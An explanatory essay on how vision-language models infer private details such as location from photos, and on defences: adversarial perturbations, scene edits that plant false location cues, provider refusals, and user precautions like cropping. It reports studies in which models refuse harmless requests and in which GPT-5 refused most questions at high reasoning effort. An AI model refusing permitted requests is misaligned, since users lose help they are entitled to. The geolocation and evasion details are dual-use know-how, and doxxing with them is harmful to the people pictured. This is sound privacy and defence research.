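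The experiment may have made the company's task easier by using curated photos and having only one person use a cloak at a time. In other ways it favoured the person with the cloak: the faces were already aligned, so the cloak didn't have to withstand an unknown way of preparing the photos, and only the closest match counted, while police may look through a list of candidates. The argument about timing holds either way, as long as recognition keeps improving. It is weaker for someone who changes their appearance in front of a camera, since they can adapt to a recogniser that is already in use. But if somebody keeps the footage, a later recogniser can search it again.

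### Perturbations against vision-language models

A face cloak doesn't stop a VLM from drawing conclusions from a room. In 2025, Fan and colleagues designed a perturbation that makes a VLM answer "unknown" to private questions while it still answers harmless ones, such as what objects are in the picture. For each picture, software minimises

L = −0.6 · log P(unknown | private question) + 0.4 · log P(unknown | harmless question)

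Each logarithm is averaged over several questions. The first term falls when the model becomes more likely to abstain on private questions, and the second falls when the model becomes less likely to abstain on harmless ones. Software repeatedly makes small changes to the pixels to lower L, but never changes a colour value by more than 6 levels out of 255.

On VPI-COCO, their public collection of pictures, this reduced the share of private questions that three VLMs answered from between 77% and 94% to between 14% and 25%. The models still answered 89% to 95% of harmless questions. Protection almost disappeared when somebody used a different model:

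| Perturbation computed for | Answered by BLIP2 | Answered by InstructBLIP | Answered by Otter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 77% | 94% | 93% |
| BLIP2 | 32% | 91% | 93% |
| InstructBLIP | 66% | 32% | 93% |
| Otter | 76% | 91% | 36% |

The top row covers all private questions, and the other rows cover only questions that the researchers had not used to compute the perturbation. The perturbation for InstructBLIP had some effect on BLIP2, which has a similar design, but a user would generally have to know in advance which model a stranger will choose. The method also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which the companies behind the leading models don't provide.

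Other methods are meant to work without that access. *GeoShield* describes one that separates geographical information from the rest of the picture, finds the regions that reveal the place, and optimises a perturbation for both those regions and the whole picture. *Disrupting Hierarchical Reasoning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReasonBreak, which targets the visual concepts that a model combines when it works out a location in steps. Across seven VLMs, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ReasonBreak raised the protection rate from 19.4% to 33.8% for tracts and from 16.8% to 33.5% for the smaller blocks. That is a large improvement on earlier methods, but the rate is still only about a third.

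*GeoShield* reports minimal damage to picture quality, but *GeoCloak* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found much more. Wu and colleagues ran GeoShield with its original settings against 11 combinations of models and geolocation methods, and it cut the share of pictures placed in the right city from 41.2% to 19.7%. But two people who compared the results with the originals gave them an average quality score of 2.53 out of 5, and some pictures contained floating text or disembodied heads. Wu and colleagues were testing a rival method of their own, although the raters didn't know which method had produced which picture.

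Perturbations also have to survive any resizing and compression by the site that hosts the picture. If a site shrinks a picture from 8,064 to 1,080 pixels wide, each new pixel is the average of about 56 old ones. Independent random changes of 6 levels would then shrink to about 0.8 levels, too small to store reliably. A carefully designed perturbation can lose less because its changes aren't random, but JPEG compression removes more of the faint detail it depends on.

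Perturbations also become less effective over time. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues computed perturbations against four image classifiers that were among the best in 2015. These worked well against other classifiers from that period but had almost no effect on later ones.

### Editing the scene

A repainted street sign is part of the picture's visible content, so it doesn't depend on tiny pixel differences. Shi and colleagues, who built GeoTrace to locate pictures, used what it revealed about cues to design a defence called GeoShift. It works in three stages:

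1. A VLM lists features that should stay the same, such as climate, terrain and plants, and chooses a false location that fits them.
2. It picks a few small cues to change, such as signs or flags, and plans replacements that all point to the false location.
3. An image editor changes those areas. Software may also add a faint watermark that names the false location.

In one example, GeoShift changed the apparent location of a picture of a ship from San Diego to Sydney by editing the ship's name, the text on a sign and the flag.

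Editing the pictures cut the share that GeoTrace, using Gemini-3-Flash, placed within 1 km from 25.71% to 3.81%, and the share within 25 km from 58.48% to 12.00%. The median error rose from 9 km to 1,156 km. In tests with GPT-5-mini, compressing the edited pictures, or shrinking and enlarging them again, hardly changed the protection. Planning the edits with an open model on the user's own computer was less effective, with 9.33% of pictures still placed within 1 km, and the editing itself still used Google's servers.

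Shi and colleagues also tested observers who knew about the defence. Telling the model to ignore details and match the overall appearance raised the share within 1 km to 5.71%. Asking for three locations and counting any correct one raised it to 9.02%, partly because three guesses have a better chance of being right than one. Telling the model to discard conflicting cues reduced the median error to 749 km, which is still far too large to find a street.

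The remaining failures suggest how this protection could weaken. In 35% of them, the scene had a distinctive combination of features that small edits couldn't disguise. In the other 65%, the model detected contradictions between the cues and rejected the false ones. These percentages fit 7 and 13 of the 20 pictures that Gemini-3-Flash still placed within 1 km of their true locations. Future models will probably detect more contradictions in pictures that have already been published. Contradictions are also easier to detect when several pictures of the same place have been edited to point to different cities.

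### Two systems called GeoCloak

Wu and colleagues' GeoCloak finds cues to a photo's location, edits them, and checks whether a VLM can still work it out. If the VLM can, GeoCloak tries again, for up to 20 rounds, and may add a perturbation. It undoes any edit that changes the main objects or makes the picture too different from the original.

*GeoCloak* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system unrelated to the other one with that name. It selects one small but informative cue in a picture and makes three versions, one with the cue removed, one with it replaced and one with a misleading cue added. It keeps the version that moves the location guess of OpenAI's o3 model the farthest.

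| | Wu and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| User has to supply the true location | Yes | No |
| Right city before protection | 41.2%, average of 11 combinations | 44.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Right city after protection | 9.9% | 11.8% |
| Quality of the result | 4.43 out of 5, two raters | 85.4% judged natural, 20 people |
| Work per picture | Typically 8 minutes and $0.32 | Three edits of about 25 seconds each, plus five or six model queries |

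The accuracy figures come from different pictures, so they don't show which system is better. Wu and colleagues excluded pictures dominated by world-famous landmarks, reasoning that people who take them probably don't mind revealing the place. Xu and colleagues' figures come from 172 of the DoxBench pictures. Gemini wasn't used to choose those edits, so its result shows that the protection transferred to another model.

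Wu and colleagues also tested whether an observer who expects the edits can overcome them. When they told five VLMs to look for manipulated cues, the models placed an average of 15.9% of edited pictures in the right city, up from 11.1%. Training a model on edited pictures with their true locations raised its accuracy on such pictures from 6.4% to 11.3%, still less than half its 24.5% accuracy on unedited ones. Face cloaks had failed completely against a similar countermeasure. But these tests used models available in 2026, so they cannot show how well the edits will work against later models.

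### What editing costs in truthfulness

Removing a cue works much less well than inventing one, though it would be more honest. In GeoTrace's tests with GPT-5-mini, removing revealing cues reduced the share of pictures located to within 1 km from 16.95% to 10.86%, while GeoShift reduced it to 2.48%. When Xu and colleagues covered the most revealing cue with a white patch, o3's accuracy for the city fell only from 28.64% to 25.41%. Their full system reduced it to 9.35%, though it had the advantage of choosing the best of three edits.

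When one cue is removed from a photo, a VLM can often use others. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, o3 still placed a shopping street in Columbus, Ohio, after they edited out the front of a Tiffany & Co. shop. Adding a plaque about the Cuban writer José Martí changed its guess to Florida.

The most effective edits therefore add false information to the picture, which misleads people as well as models. In an example from Wu and colleagues, edits changed a Moroccan number plate to a French one and a Moroccan-style sofa to a European one. This may do little harm in a picture of somebody's lunch, but it could matter a great deal in an advertisement for a flat, a photo for an insurance claim, or footage that a journalist needs to verify. If the false location is a real place, an angry stranger might also turn up at somebody else's door.

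High scores for naturalness don't make edited pictures more truthful. Xu and colleagues asked people whether pictures looked physically plausible, not whether they were geographically correct, so a convincing but false picture scores well. Both teams acknowledge that others could misuse such editing to deceive people. Labelling the picture as edited would be more truthful, but might also lead an observer to distrust the signs.

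The edits can also create a privacy problem. Wu and colleagues' main version sends the original picture and its true location to the companies that run the models. They tested another version with open models that users can run on their own equipment. On one collection, that version reduced the share of pictures placed in the right city from 24.1% to 7.4%, while the main version reduced it to 4.0%.

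### When the provider refuses

A company that runs a VLM can train it not to reveal locations or other private attributes, which can protect people who have never heard of these tools. But this protection covers only that company's service. A blanket refusal also blocks people who want to know where an old family photo was taken, and journalists who need to check whether a picture shows the city named in its caption.

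In *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026) argue that whether a model should reveal a photo's location depends on the picture. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people share it. A tourist in front of a famous landmark probably expects others to recognise the place. A protester in the background of someone else's photo may not, and could suffer if the authorities learned where the protest took place.

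To test whether models make this distinction, Yang and colleagues collected 1,200 real pictures, most of which showed people. Annotators first answered questions about each picture, such as whether the photographer meant to show the location and whether any faces were visible. They then chose how much a model should reveal: nothing, only the city or country, or the exact location. Under the guidelines, a model should reveal nothing about certain pictures, such as those of children or politically sensitive events. Two annotators who labelled the same 200 pictures agreed well (0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

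The researchers tested 14 models in two ways. In one test, they gave the model a summary of the guidelines and asked it to choose a level from a list. In the other, they only asked it where the picture was taken.

| Model | Right level, with guidelines | Right level, when simply asked |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.6% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5 | 64.7% | 45.3% |
| o3 | 53.3% | 49.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47.8% | 49.3% |
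| Random guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% |

When asked without guidelines, no model correctly judged how much to reveal for more than half of the pictures. GPT-5 revealed too much in 47.6% of cases, even though it correctly answered 84.5% of the questions about the photographer's intentions. Some models also refused harmless requests, so making every model more cautious would reduce excessive disclosure but increase unnecessary refusals. GPT-5 and Gemini did much better with the guidelines, which suggests that part of the problem is their default behavior. More recent models may behave differently.

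The 47.6% figure is probably too high for ordinary photo albums, because the researchers selected pictures with sensitive content. The labels also record what trained annotators considered appropriate, and the people in the pictures might disagree.

Contextual integrity also depends on who receives the information, which is a harder problem. A woman who has forgotten where she took a photo and a man who is trying to find her can upload the same picture with the same question. Even a model that assessed every picture perfectly could not distinguish these two users by the picture and question alone.

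*Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (2026) uses Yang and colleagues' pictures to test a way to make four open models adjust their answers to suit the context. However, whoever runs an open model decides whether to use such a safeguard.

### What an ordinary user can do

**Posting fewer pictures** often helps less than people might expect. If one in 20 unrelated pictures shows something as explicit as a work badge, posting 20 pictures instead of 40 lowers the chance of exposing at least one such detail from 87% to 64%. Leaving out revealing pictures works better than leaving out pictures at random, but cues that look harmless alone are easy to miss. Neither approach affects what friends post.

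**Posting later** protects facts that soon go out of date. A family that shares its holiday videos after returning home avoids telling burglars that the house is empty. If the woman from the baking forum posts her cake on a random day in the month after her birthday, the date of the post leaves about 30 possible birthdays instead of one. A delay does not hide her address, because the church tower will still be there next month.

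**Choosing a smaller audience** keeps a picture away from most strangers and from companies that scrape public pages. It also helps as models improve, because they can't run a better model later on a picture they never obtained. The platform still has the picture, and any viewer can pass it on. If each viewer independently has a 0.5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 63% with 200 viewers and 10% with 20.

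**Cropping** permanently removes whatever is outside the new frame, provided that the saved file doesn't keep the original or an uncropped preview. Later models can't analyse what isn't in the file, and cropping adds nothing false to the picture. The closest measurements come from tests in which researchers removed or covered cues. This cut precise locations by about a third in one case and correct cities by about a ninth in the other. A tight crop should often do better because it removes many cues at once. If the woman crops her picture to the cake, the timetable, the tablets and the church tower disappear, but the candles still show her age, and the worktop may still match an estate agent's photo.

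## Why exposure grows and what limits it

Cropping a picture, showing it to fewer people and posting under a pseudonym each reduce a different part of the risk, and the parts multiply. For one kind of fact, such as the area where somebody lives, the number of correct conclusions that an observer can expect to attach to the right person is

E = N × c × r × t

Here N is the number of pictures the observer has, c is the share of them that contain a usable cue, r is the chance that a model reads such a cue correctly, and t is the chance that the observer can link the result to the right person. Cropping lowers c, a smaller audience lowers N for most observers, and a pseudonym lowers t. None of these changes r, which depends mainly on the model.

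### One person and a million people

Suppose the woman from the baking forum has posted 200 pictures, and 5% of them contain a cue to her neighbourhood. A model reads such a cue correctly 40% of the time, and the observer has a 50% chance of identifying her. With these invented numbers, E = 200 × 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 2.

That average is misleading for a single person. Her pictures all belong to one account, so the observer can link either all of them to her or none. With ten usable pictures, a model will almost certainly read at least one correctly. The chance that the observer connects her name to her neighbourhood is therefore 0.5 × (1 − 0.6¹⁰), or 49.7%.

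The result is different for a million people who have posted one picture each, even with the same percentages:

| Change | One person with 200 pictures: chance of exposure | A million people with one picture each: people exposed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 10,000 |
| Half as many pictures | 46.1% | 5,000 |
| 10% of pictures contain a cue | 50.0% | 20,000 |
| Model reads 80% of cues correctly | 50.0% | 20,000 |
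| Model reads 10% of cues correctly | 32.6% | 2,500 |
| Observer knows who posted each picture | 99.4% | 20,000 |

In the large group, doubling any factor doubles the number of people exposed. A better model barely changes the woman's risk, because even a mediocre one has ten chances to succeed. Nearly all of her remaining protection comes from her pseudonym, and she would lose it if one selfie were matched to her real identity.

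The calculation assumes that the ten readings are independent. If all ten pictures show the same church tower, a model that fails to recognise it once may fail every time, so a better model matters more.

### Does inference improve with general capability?

Tömekçe and colleagues concluded in 2024 that models get better at inferring private attributes from images as their general capabilities improve. The seven models they tested ranked in nearly the same order on this task as on MMMU, a public test of reasoning about images.

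That order was less stable than it looks. Only 1.6 percentage points, or about nine of the 554 labels, separated the models in fourth through sixth place. The researchers also gave each open model whichever of two prompts suited it better. If they had used GPT-4V's prompt for all seven models, CogAgent-VQA would have scored 55.2% instead of 66.4% and fallen from second place to sixth. Using the better prompt makes sense for estimating risk, but it means the ranking partly reflects the choice of prompts.

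Even a perfect match would only be a correlation between models from different companies at one moment. Evidence of a trend requires giving successive versions of a model the same pictures and questions. *MultiPriv* allows a few such comparisons. Its perception score measures how well a model detects, reads and locates private details:

| Company | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Phi-3-vision: 0.07 | Phi-4-multimodal: 0.33 |
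| Meta | Llama 3.2 11B: 0.27 | Llama 4 Scout: 0.38 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 0.34 | GPT-5: 0.51 |

All three companies' later models did better, and Microsoft's intermediate version, Phi-3.5-vision, scored 0.24. Part of Microsoft's gain may come from better handling of Chinese, since Phi-3-vision scored zero on the Chinese questions about direct identifiers, such as names and faces.

The benchmark shows no such rise in scores for linking facts about a person. Refusals limited GPT-4o's score to 0.56 and GPT-5's to 0.46. GPT-5 refused more often as its reasoning effort increased, from 30% of questions at the low setting to 68% at the high one. A more capable model can therefore expose less private information if its developer trains it to refuse and the user has no other model to use.

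Geolocation accuracy varies widely between models. On the Flickr photos used by Jiang and colleagues, Gemini-3.8-Flash placed 24.34% within 1 km of the true location and GPT-6.1-Sol placed 17.17%, while two open Qwen models from 2025 each placed less than 3%. The models differ in age, size and developer, so it is unclear which of these differences matters. On street-level pictures, the larger Qwen model named the right country less often than the smaller one (34.88% against 38.32%).

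A model with a lower general score can also be better at locating photos. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, more than half of them about pictures. GPT-6.1 Sol got 96.1% right on a single try and Gemini 3.8 Flash got 87.1%, yet Gemini was clearly better at locating photos. Google may have trained its models on more geographic material. Its older Gemini Pro also beat GPT-4V at recognising where a picture was taken but did worse on most other attributes.

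Newer models aren't always better. When Bellingcat repeated its geolocation trial in 2025, GPT-5 did worse than OpenAI's earlier model, according to GIJN. Scores from separate studies can't replace a repeated test. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 19.7% of the DoxBench photos within 564 metres in 2025, and Jin and colleagues reported 40.2% within 500 metres for Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2026. These figures don't show how much of the difference comes from better models and how much from different tests.

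Newer versions of the same models have thus become better at recognizing private details. For inference, the evidence is mostly a correlation, with some large exceptions. Better recognition should still raise r wherever earlier models failed because they couldn't read a detail.

### The price of an inference

GPT-4V's $12 bill for 554 answers comes to 2.2 cents each. The researchers' own labels cost $2.53 each, about 117 times as much.

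Prices have fallen quickly since then. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks. The price fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. It fell fastest, at 75-fold per year, soon after a level of performance first became available, and slowed to 4.7-fold per year two years later.

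If the price of inferring private facts from photographs fell at the average rate of 13-fold a year, a GPT-4V-quality answer would drop from 2.2 cents to about 0.013 cents in two years. Asking eight questions about each of the woman's 200 pictures would then cost about 20 cents instead of $35. But the benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games such as chess, so the rate for photographs may differ. An answer would cost 0.045 cents after two years if prices fell sevenfold a year, the low end of the range for games, and 0.006 cents if they fell 19-fold a year, the high end for mathematics.

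The price of the best result has not fallen in the same way. GeoTrace cost about 18 cents per picture in 2026, eight times as much as a GPT-4V answer in 2024. A stalker interested in one person could easily afford either. The falling price matters most to someone who wants to search a million people's pictures and would never have paid $2.53 for each.

### More pictures and more observers

Tömekçe and colleagues cite a figure of about 1.8 billion images uploaded per day in 2014. *More than Meets the Eye* gives a more recent figure of 14 billion. The two counts may cover different services, but if they are comparable, daily uploads grew by about 20% a year.

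No observer has all of these pictures, so exposure depends on how many reach each observer. **Album access** can raise N from the 200 pictures a person posted to the 10,000 on their phone. It can also raise t to almost 1, because an app's user account usually identifies the phone's owner. The table above shows how much raising t matters for one person. A thief who breaks into **cloud storage** gets a similar N and t, often with the owner's name on the account.

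**Wearable cameras** take pictures without the wearer choosing each one. A camera that takes one picture a minute for eight hours a day produces about 175,000 a year. Most are nearly identical to others, so the number of separate cues grows much more slowly than the number of pictures.

**Open-weight models**, which anyone can download and run, increase the number of possible observers. A user can run one without sending the picture to a company that might refuse the request or keep a record of it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the leading models. That estimate is based on general measures of performance, and the lag in inferring private facts from images may differ.

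How well open models geolocate photos compared with proprietary ones depends on the test. The Decoder's *GeoVista brings open source AI geolocation to near parity* reports that GeoVista, an open model with 7 billion parameters, named the right city for 72.7% of the pictures in its developers' own test. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% and GPT-5 67.1%. But on Jiang's Flickr photos, the open models were far behind. Nobody can recall an open model after release, so its capability remains available even if every company later makes its own service refuse to geolocate photos.

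### Old pictures, new models

A picture's owner decides once whether to post it, but anyone who keeps a copy can analyse it again with every new model. The file stays the same while the other factors change. A later model may recognise a cue that an earlier one missed, which raises r. A detail that revealed nothing on its own becomes a usable cue when somebody publishes a matching property advertisement, which raises c. Adding a face to a gallery can raise t. Old cloaks fail for the same reason, since newer recognisers can identify faces despite them.

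*More than Meets the Eye* uses a 2009 street photograph of a skateboarder as an example. One of the researchers, working with commercial AI tools, estimated that the skater was 17 to 22 and probably liked alternative rock or pop-punk. They concluded from the shirt's brand, the trees, the bins and the buildings that the scene was probably in the United States, and settled on New York largely because the photographer was known to work there. A patient person could have made the same guesses about this picture in 2009, but nobody could have done so for every picture in a large collection without a great deal of work.

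Exposure is limited because a model can't recover a detail that the file never contained, and because many facts go out of date. If 10% of people move each year, regardless of how long they have lived at their address, an address from a ten-year-old picture is still right for 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of people. But a date of birth doesn't change, and it stays true that somebody once had a serious illness or attended a protest.

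### What people expect a picture to reveal

People decide what to post based on what they notice. Participants in *More than Meets the Eye* mostly reacted to only one of two unrelated background objects. Those objects included medicine and a landmark, like the tablets and the church tower in the kitchen picture.

Someone who reacts this way may hide the tablets but leave the tower in view, and others can ask a VLM about both. However, the study measured how private pictures felt, which is not quite the same as what people thought a stranger could learn from them.

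The students in Acquisti's campus experiment who wrongly thought strangers couldn't see their main profile photo had misjudged N, regardless of what could be inferred from the photo. That survey is about 15 years old and covered one college, so the share of people who make this mistake may be quite different now.

Checking photos more carefully before posting them helps only up to a point. *HumanVQA* (2026) compared how people and models answered questions about pictures. Each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that people missed. The eleven strongest models all correctly answered 18 questions that at most half of the people got right, and nine of these came from V*, a test of small details in large photos. People checking their own photos could overlook such details, even though they know the place shown.

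### Pictures without cues and answers without evidence

Many pictures contain nothing useful, and even VIP's carefully chosen ones don't reliably reveal most attributes. A better model can use weaker cues, but it still can't infer where a baker lives from a close-up of cracked icing.

Models often answer anyway, and E leaves these answers out because it counts only correct ones. Take the million people with one picture each, and suppose that the model also names a neighbourhood for 10% of the pictures that contain no cue:

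| Source of the answer | Answers tied to a person |
|---|---|
| Cue read correctly | 10,000 |
| Cue read wrongly | 15,000 |
| No cue in the picture | 47,500 |

About one in seven of these 72,500 answers is right. If the model read 80% of cues correctly instead of 40%, the share of right answers would rise only to 28%. A model that reliably abstained when there was no cue would help the observer more.

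Current models rarely decline to answer. Of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, only 4% gave nothing definite. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their wrong answers, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. The researchers did not check how often correct answers contained similar doubts, so these figures can't show whether answers that express doubt are more likely to be wrong.

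Finding the errors costs much more than making the inferences. At 0.013 cents each, a million answers would cost about $130. Checking 72,500 of them would cost about $183,000 at the 2024 price of $2.53 per label. An investigator who needs to be right has to pay for these checks, but a fraudster who sends the same message to everyone on the list may skip them.

More pictures don't help with every factor either, since a larger gallery of faces also contains more lookalikes.

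### Errors in visual perception

Kelly and colleagues attributed 73% of the wrong answers from their 18 models to visual perception. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). In 16% of the failed cases, the model had trouble with objects that were partly hidden or overlapping, as objects in ordinary rooms often are.

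About 40% of the failed cases were near misses, in which a count was off by one or a single element was wrong. Such an error matters little in a count of coffee mugs, but one wrong digit in a house number gives the wrong address.

Longer reasoning does little to correct a misread picture. The researchers measured how often a model answered all four versions of a question correctly on all four tries. When they reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, this score fell by 42.4 percentage points for mathematics and symbols but by only 3.1 for vision.

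*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) points to a similar weakness. It classified 8,573 failures by 24 models on tasks that require intuitive visual reasoning and traced 53% to perception. The most common single cause, at 21%, was missing the decisive cue. With a private photo, a model might describe the whole kitchen but overlook the timetable.

An observer can partly make up for this by asking several models. *HumanVQA* includes 518 questions that at least 85% of people answered correctly. All eleven strong models solved 261 of them, and nine or more models failed on only two. Another model can therefore often detect a detail that one model misses. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because models can make the same errors. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, when five or more models failed a task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason.

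These tests also make models look worse than they would on typical pictures. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Even so, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, while individual people got 90.8% of the original versions right. "Weak" perception in the leading models means they sometimes fail at things people find easy.

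The weakness is also shrinking quickly. The table gives the same 16-answer score on vision questions for models that all came out between late July and November 2026.

| Earlier version | Score | Later version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73.9% | GPT-6.2 Astra | 90.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30.5% | Claude Fable 5.2 | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29.2% | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.0% |

Small, fast models are much less reliable. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored only 4.1%. Someone with a million pictures to search would be tempted to use such a model. For now, perception errors therefore give more protection to people who would be found only through a bulk search than to someone a stalker has already singled out and is willing to investigate with the best model available.
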